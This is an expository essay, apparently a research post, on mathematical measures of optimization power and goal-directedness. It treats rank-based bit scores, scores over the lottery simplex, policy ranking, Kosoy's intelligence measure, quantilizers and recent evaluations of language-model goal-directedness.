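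People who care about quality also have a reason to use the 37% rule. In *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution*, Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2018) consider an interviewer who sees the candidates' values but doesn't know the distribution they come from. The rule guarantees this interviewer at least 1/e of the expected value of the best candidate, and for large n no rule can guarantee a larger share. But this guarantee is for the worst case, which in their proof is a distribution where one rare value is so large that the others hardly matter. An interviewer who has reason to think the values are spread more evenly can do much better.

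In experiments on the classical problem, people tend to stop earlier than the 37% rule recommends. Bearden wonders whether the unusual payoff causes this. People who would be pleased with a very good candidate should stop earlier, so their apparent impatience might be a sensible response to different utilities. The early stopping doesn't establish this, because people who find searching tiresome would also stop early.

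### When the interviewer can see the values

An interviewer who sees each value and knows that the distribution is uniform can easily maximize the expected value. With one candidate still to come, the interviewer should hire anybody above 1/2, the average value of the last candidate. If the expected value of continuing is v, having one more candidate to see raises it to (1 + v²)/2, so the threshold with two still to come is 5/8. For large n, the expected value falls short of 1 by about 2/n, a result from 1956 that *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution* credits to Moser. The thresholds depend only on how many candidates are left, not on those already rejected.

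Earlier candidates do matter to an interviewer who wants to minimize expected rank. Suppose a candidate has a value of 0.9 and two more are still to come. If nobody so far was better, the candidate's expected final rank is 1.2, but if the interviewer has already rejected three better people, it is 4.2. This version is called Robbins' problem. The best rule depends on the values of everyone seen so far. *On optimal stopping problems with full information and rank-dependent reward* (Goldenshluger and Malinovsky, 2026) gives a step-by-step calculation of that rule. With many candidates, the rule's expected rank is known only to lie between about 1.91 and 2.33. *Algorithms for Robbins' Problem using Markov Decision Processes* (Brice, Bruss and colleagues, 2026) reports that remembering only the two or three best earlier candidates is enough to come close to the optimum.

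Two interviewers whose goal is based on rank can thus make different decisions about the same candidate, with the same number still to come, because they passed over different people whom they can no longer hire. That makes sense if the rejected candidates will compete with the person hired. Brice and colleagues give the example of a cycling team whose rivals want the same riders, where a rider's rank may matter more than their speed. The quality of the rejected candidates is irrelevant to an employer who only wants the work done well.

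## Ranking the lotteries themselves, and why the best one scores infinity

The interviewer's real options in the secretary problem were lotteries, so we could rank lotteries instead of outcomes. The score would then be based on the share of all lotteries that are at least as good as the one the agent secured. An outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery too, and the coin flip between X4 and X7 now gets a score.

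Yudkowsky's formula can stay as it is. *Measuring Optimization Power* allows for possibilities that are too numerous to count, as long as we have a measure, a rule that says how large each part of the space is. Armstrong tried this in 2012, after finding that averaging the rank scores fails. Since the eight outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, he put a uniform measure on the simplex, so that each region of it counts in proportion to its volume. The score of a lottery L is then

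S(L) = −log₂ (share of lotteries with at least the expected utility of L).

With only two outcomes, one good and one bad, the simplex is a line, and a lottery's place on it is its chance of the good outcome. If an agent secures the good outcome with probability 3/4, a quarter of the lotteries on the line are at least as good, so the agent scores 2 bits. At 7/8 it scores 3 bits. Each halving of the chance of failure adds a bit, which is a sensible way to measure reliability. But certain success is a single point at the end of the line. A point has no length, so the share of lotteries at least as good is zero and the score is infinite. Under the original rank score, certain success scores 1 bit.

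### The need for utilities

With only two outcomes, everyone who prefers the good one ranks all the lotteries the same way. With three, the simplex is a triangle, and we also have to know which lotteries are as good as the middle outcome. If the worst outcome has utility 0, the best has utility 1 and the middle one has utility m, these lotteries form a straight line from the middle outcome's corner to the opposite side. The lotteries on the better side of this line fill a share 1 − m of the triangle's area. The middle outcome therefore scores 0.15 bits if m is 0.1, 1 bit if m is 0.5, and 3.3 bits if m is 0.9, even though the ranking of the three outcomes is the same in each case.

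If we tried to avoid utilities by counting only the lotteries that stochastically dominate L, X0 would score zero and every other certain outcome would score infinity. A lottery dominates getting X1 for certain only if it gives X0 no chance, and the lotteries that give X0 no chance make up one face of the simplex, which has no volume.

So the proposal doesn't extend a ranking of outcomes to lotteries. It starts from an agent whose preferences between lotteries we already know and expresses them in bits. It does this faithfully, since a lottery with a higher expected utility always has a smaller share of lotteries at or above it. None of the reversals that the averaging rule produced can occur. These are the scores for Armstrong's three sets of utilities:

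| Utilities | Coin flip between X4 and X7 | X6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 8.21 bits | 12.30 bits |
| X7 raised to ten trillion | 7.00 bits | 0.000000000003 bits |
| X7 at ten trillion, X6 at ten trillion minus 1 | 4.00 bits | 259 bits |

In the second row, X6 is still the second best outcome, but nearly every lottery beats it, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of X7 is worth 10. In the third row, a lottery can match X6 only if it gives almost no chance to any of the six worst outcomes.

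In finance, Calès, Chalkis and Emiris (2021) use a closely related score in *The cross-sectional distribution of portfolio returns and applications*. They rate a portfolio by the percentage of possible portfolios that it outperforms. A portfolio divides money among assets as a lottery divides probability among outcomes, so the possible portfolios also form a simplex. If three assets return 0%, 1% and 1.5%, a portfolio that earns 0.866% beats half of them. Adding the same amount to all the returns, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the rating. Likewise, a lottery's score doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of a utility scale.

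### The scores of the eight outcomes

To find the scores with utilities 0 to 7, we need the distribution of a random lottery's expected utility. This is the distribution of the sum of seven independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1.

We can see why by making a random lottery out of a stick of length 1. We mark seven points on it, independently and uniformly at random, and cut it there. The lengths of the eight pieces add up to 1 and form a uniformly random point in the simplex. The length of the leftmost piece is the probability of X7, the length of the next is the probability of X6, and so on to X0 at the right end. The chance of getting X7 is then the distance from the left end to the first mark, the chance of getting at least X6 is the distance to the second mark, and the chance of getting at least X1 is the distance to the seventh. When the utilities rise in steps of 1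 from zero, the expected utility is the sum of these seven chances, and so the sum of the distances to the seven marks. We can add the distances in the order in which we made the marks, and in that order they are seven independent uniform numbers.

Statisticians call the distribution of such a sum the Irwin–Hall distribution, after Joseph Irwin and Philip Hall, who both published on it in 1927. The link to the simplex comes from a 1966 theorem by Haskell Curry and Isaac Schoenberg, which also covers unevenly spaced values. They showed that the density is a B-spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that meet at the values of the corners.

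Only the region near X7 is needed for the highest scores, and its volume is easy to find. Call the gap between a lottery's expected utility and 7 its shortfall. The lotteries with a shortfall of at most d, where d is no more than 1, fill a small corner of the simplex at X7. Along the edge that runs from X7 to X0, all of the probability that leaves X7 goes to an outcome worth 7 less, so the corner reaches a fraction d/7 of the way. Along the edge to X1 it reaches d/6 of the way, and so on up to the edge to X6, where it reaches a fraction d. The corner's share of the whole volume is the product of the seven fractions:

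share = (d/7) · (d/6) · (d/5) · (d/4) · (d/3) · (d/2) · (d/1) = d⁷/5040.

X6 has a shortfall of 1, so one lottery in 5,040 is at least as good, and X6 scores log₂ 5040, or 12.30 bits. For larger shortfalls the corner would stick out past the end of some edges, and we have to subtract the excess. The general formula in the paper by Calès and colleagues becomes, for these utilities,

share = [d⁷ − 7(d − 1)⁷ + 21(d − 2)⁷ − 35(d − 3)⁷ + …] / 5040,

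leaving out every term in which the bracket is negative. For X5, d is 2, and the share is (128 − 7)/5040, or 2.4%. For the coin flip between X4 and X7, d is 1.5, and the share is 0.34%.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Share of lotteries at least as good | Score in bits | Original rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 1 | 99.98% | 0.0003 | 0.19 |
| X2 | 2 | 97.6% | 0.04 | 0.42 |
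| X3 | 3 | 74.0% | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Baseline | 3.5 | 50% | 1 | none |
| X4 | 4 | 26.0% | 1.94 | 1 |
| X5 | 5 | 2.4% | 5.38 | 1.42 |
| Coin flip between X4 and X7 | 5.5 | 0.34% | 8.21 | none |
| X6 | 6 | 0.02% | 12.30 | 2 |
| X7 | 7 | 0% | infinite | 3 |

The coin flip now ranks between X5 and X6, where an agent with these utilities places it. The scores at the top are much higher than the original ones because a random lottery is usually mediocre, since it spreads its probability over many good and bad outcomes. About 70% of lotteries have an expected utility between 2.7 and 4.3. The default yields X6 one time in eight, but a random lottery is very rarely as good as a certain X6.

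The scores also rise without limit as a lottery approaches X7. Halving the shortfall divides the share by 2⁷, so it adds 7 bits. With n outcomes and a single best one, each halving adds n − 1 bits. A 99% chance of X7, with X6 otherwise, has a shortfall of 0.01 and scores 58.8 bits. Raising the chance to 99.9% brings the score to 82.1 bits. This increase of 0.009 in expected utility adds 23 bits, nearly twice as many as moving from X0 to X6.

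### Armstrong's objection

Armstrong had hoped that the averaging rule might work with the new scores, which reflected each outcome's place among all the lotteries. The average might have gone wrong before only because X6 scored 2 bits whatever its utility.

X7's infinite score makes that impossible. Armstrong's example is a lottery that yields X7 with probability 10^−1000 and X0 otherwise. Any positive fraction of infinity is infinite, so the lottery's average score is infinite and beats X6's. Yet almost every lottery in the simplex is better than this one. It gets about 10^−6998 bits when scored directly by its own expected utility.

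Leaving out the corner point doesn't help, because lotteries close to it can have arbitrarily high scores. A lottery that falls short of X7 by 10^−530 scores about 12,337 bits. An agent that has a one in a thousand chance of getting this lottery, and otherwise gets X0, has an average score of 12.34 bits, again higher than X6's score. The averages are wrong even when no score is very large. A coin flip between X4 and X6 has the same expected utility as X5 (5) and the same direct score (5.38 bits), but the average of the scores for X4 and X6 is 7.12 bits.

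### Splitting an outcome

The score of 12.30 bits for X6 depends on our listing exactly eight outcomes. Suppose we notice that X7 can happen in two ways that differ only in something the agent doesn't care about, such as where a photon of waste heat ends up, and we list them as two equally good outcomes. There are now nine outcomes, the simplex gains a dimension, and a uniformly random lottery gives more of its probability to the top level, because two of its nine pieces go there.

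| | Eight outcomes | X7 split in two | X0 split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| X4 | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.97 |
| X5 | 5.38 | 3.78 | 7.15 |
| Coin flip between X4 and X7 | 8.21 | 6.16 | 10.43 |
| X6 | 12.30 | 9.86 | 15.11 |
| X7 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

If X7 is split in two, the share for X6 is (8 − h)/5040, where h is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7, or about 2.59. That is one lottery in 932, or 9.86 bits. Splitting X0 has the opposite effect, because it adds another direction in which lotteries can be bad.

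We can split an outcome into as many copies as we like. If we list 100 copies of X7, X6 scores less than a thousandth of a bit, but if we list 100 copies of X0 instead, it scores 290 bits. The agent, its preferences and its result are the same in both cases. The original rank score avoids this problem as long as the copies divide the original outcome's baseline probability between them. For example, if we split X7 into two copies with a probability of 1/16 each, the chance of doing at least as well as X6 is still 1/4.

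Adding more levels between the worst and the best outcome also changes the scores. Rzeszut and Wojciechowski (2025), in *B-splines approximate the Gaussian density and Hermite functions in Schwartz seminorms*, prove that the distribution of a random point's value in the simplex approaches a bell curve as the number of corners grows. This holds even if the corners' values are unevenly spaced, provided that no small group of them dominates. The bell curve also gets narrower relative to the distance from worst to best. With a hundred evenly spaced outcomes, its standard deviation is about 3% of that distance. The outcome three quarters of the way up then scores around 61 bits, but its rank score is about 2 because a quarter of the outcomes are at least as good.

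This is an old problem in reasoning from ignorance. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, give the example of an object we know nothing about. If we ask only whether it is colourful, symmetry suggests a probability of 1/2. If "colourful" means red, blue or green, and we treat each colour as a separate yes-or-no question, there are eight equally likely combinations of answers. Seven contain at least one yes, so the probability becomes 7/8. Halpern and Koller also prove that a method of inference that ignores irrelevant information and gives the same answer under every description can conclude essentially nothing beyond what follows by logic. In their view, the choice of language itself carries a good deal of information.

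That is a fair defence of someone who has only a description to go on, but it helps less here because the baseline already gives the probability of each outcome, and splitting X7 doesn't change that. We want a measure on lotteries that is consistent with the baseline. The corresponding requirement in statistics is that uncertainty about a claim should not change when we merge or divide categories in ways that leave the claim the same. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) calls this the embedding principle.

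The Dirichlet distributions, a family of measures on the simplex, can meet the requirement. Each outcome gets a positive weight, and the uniform measure has every weight equal to 1. If we merge two outcomes, we get another Dirichlet distribution, in which the merged outcome's weight is the sum of the original two. So we can split X7 without changing any score by giving each copy a weight of 1/2.

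The repair requires another arbitrary choice, because the baseline fixes the ratios of the weights but not their total. If the total is very small, a random lottery nearly always gives almost all its probability to one outcome. The coin flip between X4 and X7 then scores about 2 bits, since a quarter of these lotteries are close to X6 or X7 and beat it. As the total grows, random lotteries concentrate near the baseline, and the coin flip's score grows without limit. The 8.21 bits in the table is the score for a total weight of 8, and nothing about the agent or its situation favours 8 over any other number. The choice of total doesn't affect the score of X7, which is always infinity.

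### Replies to the infinite score

One commenter on Armstrong's argument didn't find the infinite score strange, because nobody in the real world achieves absolute certainty. We would indeed never have to assign an infinite score, but we would have to score very reliable agents, and their scores depend mostly on how small their chance of failure is. The difference between failing once in a million tries and once in two million is hard to measure and makes little difference to an agent's expected utility. Yet that improvement adds 7 bits to the score if we list eight outcomes and only 1 bit if we list two, so how much extra reliability raises the score depends on how many outcomes we chose to list.

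Altair has defended infinite scores in a related case, where the possible results are all the numbers from 0 to 1 and the baseline makes them equally likely. Only a result exactly at the best end scores infinity there, and Altair argues that such a result really would be infinitely surprising. This is convincing, because the baseline gives that exact point probability zero. But the baseline gives X7 a probability of one in eight, so anyone who sees it happen should be 3 bits surprised. A lottery drawn at random from the simplex has probability zero of being exactly the one that makes X7 certain, and nothing in the situation draws lotteries at random.

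We can also remove the infinity by dropping the logarithm, as the portfolio rating does. X7 then beats 100% of lotteries, X6 beats 99.98% and the coin flip beats 99.66%. The order stays the same, but the scores are no longer in bits, the best lotteries crowd together just below 100%, and the percentages still change when we split an outcome.

The best reply came from the same commenter, who argued that nobody should have expected the averaging rule to hold in the simplex. As with the original rank scores, averaging works only if equal steps in utility add equal numbers of bits, but going from X4 to X5 adds 3.4 bits and going from X5 to X6 adds 6.9. The example with 10^−1000 is therefore an objection to keeping both the simplex scores and the averaging rule, and it doesn't affect someone who gives up averaging and scores every lottery directly.

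### Uncertainty about outcomes

Armstrong had another objection, which doesn't involve averaging. For a Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, a lottery expresses uncertainty about which outcome will happen, so it doesn't belong on a list of outcomes with X4 and X7.

Suppose the agent has arranged for a coin to decide between X4 and X7. Someone tosses the coin and covers it. Until we look, the agent's result is a lottery that scores 8.21 bits. When we look, we learn that the result is either X4, which scores 1.94 bits, or X7, which scores infinity. Each has probability 1/2, so the score we should expect after looking is infinite, although looking changes nothing that the agent did. An agent that does nothing gets the baseline lottery, which scores 1 bit. That lottery has a one-in-eight chance of X7, so the agent's expected score after we look is also infinite.

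Expected utility behaves better, because its value before we look, 5.5, is the average of its two possible values afterwards, 4 and 7. A score that treats lotteries as outcomes has to distinguish between an agent that got X7 and an agent that was certain to get X7. Once we know that X7 happened, we can no longer tell them apart by our own uncertainty, so we have to fix a moment, such as when the agent acts, and use the probabilities from that moment. This is reasonable if we want to judge the agent's plan instead of its luck, but it makes the score a property of the plan, and we then need to compare the plan with other plans.

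The uniform measure on the simplex is a poor substitute for those. If we draw a lottery uniformly at random and then draw an outcome from it, each of the eight outcomes has probability 1/8, exactly as under the baseline. A Bayesian who cares about outcomes can't distinguish this two-stage procedure from the baseline, and the same holds for every Dirichlet distribution with equal weights. The baseline therefore gives no reason to choose one of these measures over another, although they give the coin flip very different scores.

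The simplex makes more sense for the portfolios. An investor who puts half the money into each of two assets gets the average of their returns, and this mixture is another option the investor can buy. An investor who isn't allowed to borrow or bet against an asset can choose any point in the simplex, so it is natural to ask how many of the available portfolios did worse.

An agent's options seldom look like that. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one that brings about X5 and one that brings about X6. An agent that presses the better button scores 12.30 bits, because only one lottery in 5,040 is as good as X6, even though someone who pressed a button at random would do as well half the time.

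## Ranking policies by their expected utility

One bit seems a fair score for pressing the better of two buttons. We get this score by comparing what the agent did with what else it could have done, leaving out lotteries it could not bring about.

A policy is a rule or plan that fixes what the agent does. It can be a single action, such as pressing a button, or a full set of instructions for responding to anything the agent might observe. Each policy leads to a lottery over outcomes, so we can work out the expected utility of every available policy and ask what share of them do at least as well as the one the agent followed. The score of a policy π is

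T(π) = −log₂ P(a random policy has at least the expected utility of π).

Suppose there are 100 equally weighted plans, and three of them have an expected utility of 5.5 or more. A plan worth exactly 5.5 then scores log₂(100/3), or 5.06 bits.

The idea of ranking policies by their expected utility is as old as the rank score. Yudkowsky mentioned it in *Optimization* and again in *Measuring Optimization Power*, whose sixth point is about how improbably high a plan's expected utility is, relative to a measure over all possible plans. A commenter on Armstrong's argument arrived at the same idea by a different route. The commenter thought many of Armstrong's problems came from starting with final states of the world. If we start with the system's possible outputs, we have no mixtures to deal with, because a system can't half-produce one output and half-produce another. One output may lead to X4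 and another to X7 without any output leading to a coin flip between them.

To see what this repairs, suppose the agent has four plans. It can do nothing and accept the baseline lottery, secure X5, secure X6, or arrange the coin flip between X4 and X7. These are the scores, in bits, for Armstrong's three sets of utilities:

| Utilities | Do nothing | X5 | Coin flip | X6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 2 |
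| X7 raised to ten trillion | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.42 |
| X7 at ten trillion, X6 at ten trillion minus 1 | 0.42 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The order is right in every row because we compare the lotteries by expected utility before we count anything. Splitting X7 into two equally good versions has no effect, since every plan keeps the same expected utility. Adding eight outcomes worse than X0 raised the rank score of X6 from 2 bits to 3, but it has no effect here as long as none of the plans can lead to those outcomes.

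### Large leads and useless plans

The best of 100 plans scores 6.64 bits, no matter how much more expected utility it has than the second best. We used the distances between lotteries to rank the plans, but the score depends only on the ranking. Altair's argument about the two tails therefore applies to plans as well as to outcomes.

In the discussion of that argument in 2012, a commenter proposed a measure that keeps the distances between the plans' expected utilities. It is the plan's expected utility minus the average over all the agent's options, divided by their standard deviation. Changing the zero or the unit of the utility scale doesn't affect the result. If 100 plans are worth 0, 1, 2, ..., 99, the best is 1.71 standard deviations above the average. If the best is worth a million instead, it is 9.95 above. No plan out of 100 can be further above the average than that, so even this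 measure has a ceiling that depends on how many plans we count.

A worse problem is that the bit score depends on how many useless plans are counted. Adding 900 useless plans to the original 100 raises the score of the plan worth 5.5 from 5.06 bits to 8.38, because it is now among the best three of 1,000. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that has to print a whole number and wants it to be as small as possible. The agent prints 0, which scores 33 bits if its printer can handle ten digits and 66 if it can handle twenty, although printing 0 is no harder with the second printer.

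A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a related objection: finding the top of a single hill seems easier than finding the highest peak among many, yet a random point may be equally unlikely to be as high in both cases. Yudkowsky replied that this is a question about effort, which depends on who is searching, since a problem that one mind solves with a short program can stump another. The reply is fair, but it means that a high score is no evidence that the agent did anything difficult.

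### Random and continuous choices

Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between the best and worst of its 100 plans. The best scores 6.64 bits and the worst scores 0, so the average is 3.32 bits, the score of the tenth-best plan. But if the plans' expected utilities are evenly spaced, the coin toss is no better than a middle-ranked plan. Averaging the rank scores of plans therefore leads to the same error as averaging the rank scores of outcomes.

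We can avoid this problem by calculating the mixture's expected utility and ranking it among the 100 plans. In this example, half of the plans do at least as well, so the mixture scores 1 bit. A mixture is never better than the better of its two parts, so some plan on the list always does at least as well and the score stays finite. We shouldn't add every possible mixture to the list, because the original plans would become the corners of a simplex and the best one would again score infinity.

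Infinite scores also appear without any mixing when the agent has a continuous range of options. Suppose someone wants to throw a ball as far as possible over flat ground and can choose any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Ignoring air resistance, the best angle is 45 degrees. If all angles are equally likely, a throw at 44 degrees scores 5.49 bits, because only angles from 44 to 46 degrees do at least as well. A throw at 44.5 degrees scores 6.49 bits. The score rises by one bit each time the error halves, so it is infinite at exactly 45 degrees.

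Nobody can control an angle that precisely, so we could divide the range into 1,000 settings. The best setting then scores about 10 bits. With 10,000 settings, the best one scores about 13 bits, even though the throw goes practically the same distance.

### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, weights policies by their simplicity instead of counting them. If a computer can follow a policy π, the policy's Kolmogorov complexity, K(π), is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. If we write programs by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

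This keeps the scores finite. If a 20-bit program produces the policy π, a random program produces π with probability at least 2⁻²⁰. The chance of drawing a policy at least as good as π can't be lower than that, so π scores at most 20 bits. The best policy also has a finite score, as long as some program produces it. A short program can produce "Throw at 45 degrees", so its score is modest here, whereas it was infinite when all angles were equally likely.

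*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, defines an agent's intelligence in this way, with losses in place of utilities:

g = −log P(a policy drawn from ξ has an expected loss no higher than the agent's).

Here ξ is a baseline mixture of policies, in which Kosoy and Appel suggest making simpler policies more likely. They note that g can't be infinite, but it should have no upper limit, because an agent could search by brute force for a policy as close to optimal as we like.

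To use this formula we have to know what the agent wants and believes. Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence is for cases where we know only its behaviour. By the original definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ with at least the expected utility of π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

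The prior ζ represents the agent's beliefs about its environment before it observes anything, and we use it to calculate the expected utilities. C is a measure of complexity. D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the KL divergence, which here measures, in bits, how far the agent's supposed beliefs are from ζ₀, a standard prior that favours simple environments. So π has a high score if every policy that does as well is much more complex than the goal and the beliefs combined. Kosoy points out that, if we fix U and ζ, this is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and 2 to the power −C as their weights.

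We have to subtract the complexity of the goal because any behaviour is optimal for some goal, as a rock is for staying where it is. Suppose a policy is a list of random moves that takes 5,000 bits to write down. It is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly those moves, but that function also takes about 5,000 bits to describe, so the score is about zero. Now suppose another policy serves a goal that takes 1,000 bits to describe together with the beliefs, and no program shorter than 5,000 bits serves that goal as well. This policy's score is at least 4,000.

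*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) gives a later version:

g(π) = sup [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π. The supremum (the maximum, or the limit if there is no maximum) is over utility functions U and universal Turing machines M, which are idealized computers that can run any program. The choice of M determines the prior. A computable policy can't score much more than K(π), so Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer can run, has an infinite score.

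This version doesn't require anyone to decide which useless plans to list. Measuring program lengths in a different programming language changes the scores by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the policy. That amount could easily exceed the entire score of an agent with two buttons, so the measure is useless for small examples. For large ones, it serves as a theoretical ideal, because no procedure can calculate K for every policy.

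The minimum in the formula also depends only on the simplest policy that does as well, whereas a probability adds up the weights of all such policies. If many slightly longer programs do as well, the score based on probability could be lower. Kosoy lists as an open problem whether the two scores can differ by more than a constant.

A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objected that some very agentic programs may have low scores, because explicit methods of optimization are simple. In chess, for example, a program that plays perfectly by following every line of play to the end is hardly longer than the rules, which are already part of the description of the goal. Since this short program does as well as any player, even a perfect player would score close to zero for the goal of winning.

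The objection is strong against any version that counts only program length. In Kosoy's original definition, C also includes the computing time and memory needed to prepare and run a policy. C uses the logarithms of the times, so a brute-force search through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as n more bits of program. Including time raises the score of an agent that finds good moves quickly. But a search through 10⁴⁰ positions adds only about 133 bits if each doubling of the time adds one bit, so the result depends heavily on the weight we give to time.

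### What "without the agent" means

All these scores compare the agent with a baseline. Armstrong saw a problem with the rank score's baseline, which leaves out the agent's efforts. A complete outcome includes whether the agent exists. The X6 that the agent brings about contains the agent, unlike the X6 that had a one-in-eight chance of happening anyway. We have to decide which differences to ignore before we can call them the same outcome. Some of the worlds we need to match are also impossible. There is no X0 with the agent in it, because an agent that always secures X6 would never allow X0.

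Armstrong suggested sorting worlds into coarse groups and ignoring the differences within a group. This works well for a chess program, since we can group the worlds by who won, but badly for an agent that wants to survive, because the worlds without the agent differ in what it cares about.

In the same year, Altair asked what it would mean for the agent to be absent. The matter that makes up the agent could be gone, it could be there without acting, or the agent could never have existed. These may be nearly equivalent for a computer program in a box, but it is harder to say what the world would be like without evolution.

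One commenter proposed keeping the agent in place and replacing its output with noise. If an AI affects the world only through a network connection that carries a billion bits a second, it could send any of 2 to the power of a billion signals each second, and we treat them all as equally likely. The baseline is then a measure over policies. The agent is present in every case we compare, so we don't have to match worlds that contain it with worlds that don't.

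Using random outputs as the baseline also changes what we measure. Armstrong wanted to know how powerful a system is, so he accepted that a foolish king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. If we instead compare what each of them does with what else he could have done, the peasant may well score higher. Armstrong's measure is probably the better one for judging how dangerous a system is, but not for comparing the skill of two chess programs.

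Random outputs also have defects. Altair objected that forest fires, natural selection and car factories have no clear list of outputs, and that we need a reason to treat the outputs on any list as equally likely. It also matters where we draw the line between the agent and the rest of the world. Suppose someone's arm is paralysed. If the damage is in the nerves, the brain can still send the same signals, but they have less effect. If the damage is in the brain, it can no longer send some of those signals, so the set of options changes even though the disability is the same.

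Altair's third objection was that random outputs can be very destructive. For example, a car hits things if its controls move at random. Suppose 999 of 1,000 possible sequences of pedal and steering movements end in a crash and the other leaves the car parked. Leaving it parked then scores almost 10 bits, even though it doesn't change expected utility and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted an agent that leaves expected utility unchanged to score zero.

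The commenter answered that a car is already the product of a lot of optimization, so mishandling it is bound to do harm, whereas a stupid program on an ordinary computer mostly does nothing. This reasonably explains why the car scores so highly, but it also implies that the score depends on what someone has connected the agent to.

A third kind of baseline assumes some competence. *Measuring Optimization Power* observes that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could hardly have found them. If one random chess move in 32 is at least as good as a player's move, that move scores 5 bits against random moves. If one club player in four would have found a move as good, the same move scores 2 bits against club players. Both scores are correct, but we need to know the baseline to interpret either one.

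Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a 2016 design for a limited AI agent, uses a baseline of this kind. The baseline is a distribution over actions that we consider fairly safe, such as the things people usually do. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best 1%, say, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. Any action it picks scores at least 6.64 bits. No action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the baseline, so the expected harm is at most 100 times the baseline's, even if the utility function leaves that harm out. Each extra bit we require doubles this limit.

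### Recent measures of goal-directedness

Since 2024, several researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, mostly to monitor AI. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how well a goal predicts what the system does. They take the most random policy at each achievable level of expected utility, then choose the one that best predicts the system's actions. The score is how much better that policy predicts the actions than a policy that makes all actions equally likely.

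In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Assigning the correct probability of 80% to this move gives an average log probability of −0.50, in natural logarithms, and assigning 50% gives −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit.

Ranking policies gives that second mouse 2 bits. It has four policies that involve no chance (always left, always right, towards the cheese, away from it), and only one of them always gets the cheese. The two measures differ because the mouse makes a single two-way decision, while a policy must cover both places where the cheese might be. They also differ for a mouse that always runs away from the cheese. It has the worst policy, so it scores 0 in the ranking, but MacDermott and colleagues give it 1 bit because its behaviour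 is just as unlikely to be an accident. They mention that one could put a minus sign in front of such scores.

The measures are otherwise alike. Neither depends on the zero or the unit of the utility scale, and both are lower when a goal is easier to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested this by enlarging the target area in a small grid world from one square to four. The score for perfect performance fell as the target grew, because more policies could do well.

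Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a system's use of its abilities from the abilities themselves. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the system's abilities − random performance),

where each performance is an expected total reward. A score of 0 means the system does no better than random actions, and 1 means it makes full use of what it can do.

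In one of the tasks Everitt and colleagues used, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can repeat its measurements, which are noisy. With three blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the best pair 16.25. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.2 but actually averages 15.9. It gains 0.9 centimetres over a random pair when it could have gained 1.2, so its goal-directedness is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. To find out how well each model could measure, Everitt and colleagues tested measuring as a separate task and then simulated towers built with errors of that size. Most of the models they tested, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

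This formula keeps the distances between utilities that the bit score discards, and adding useless plans inflates it less. Suppose the 100 plans in the first example average 3.5 and the best is worth 6. The plan worth 5.5 then scores 0.80. Adding 900 plans worth nothing raises this to 0.91, and no number of useless plans can raise it above 1. But the best plan always scores 1, regardless of how far ahead of the others it is.

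In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. They point out that if there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. This isn't a problem for a ranking of policies, because all policies tie and each scores 0 bits, which is the right score when nothing the mouse does makes a difference.

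Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how precisely we state a goal is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. If a quarter of the player's possible plans would win the match and one in 32 would win by that margin, the same play scores 2 bits or 5, depending on the goal. They also imagine two mice competing for the cheese. The best move for each depends on what the other does, so we can't calculate a policy's expected utility without assuming something about the opponent.

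They conclude that goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This conclusion is fair when we have to guess the goal from behaviour, but it has less force against the tests with blocks, where the experimenters set the goal themselves.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can in principle reveal an agent's unknown goal, but only if the agent is a perfect maximizer that behaves consistently in new environments. The observer must also see everything and be free to design those environments. These conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models, so the paper looks for traces of the goal inside the model instead.

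Another approach uses only an ordinal scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates a system's purpose in levels. At level 0 the system only reacts, at level 1 it can restate a goal but is easily diverted from it, and at level 2 it keeps to a goal within a single context.

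## Measuring the smallest change that would do as well

Ranking policies by expected utility puts them in the right order, but the best of 100 plans scores 6.64 bits no matter how far ahead it is. The score can reflect the size of the lead only if it uses the utilities themselves. But the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, while 0 bits and 1 bit should mean the same thing for every agent.

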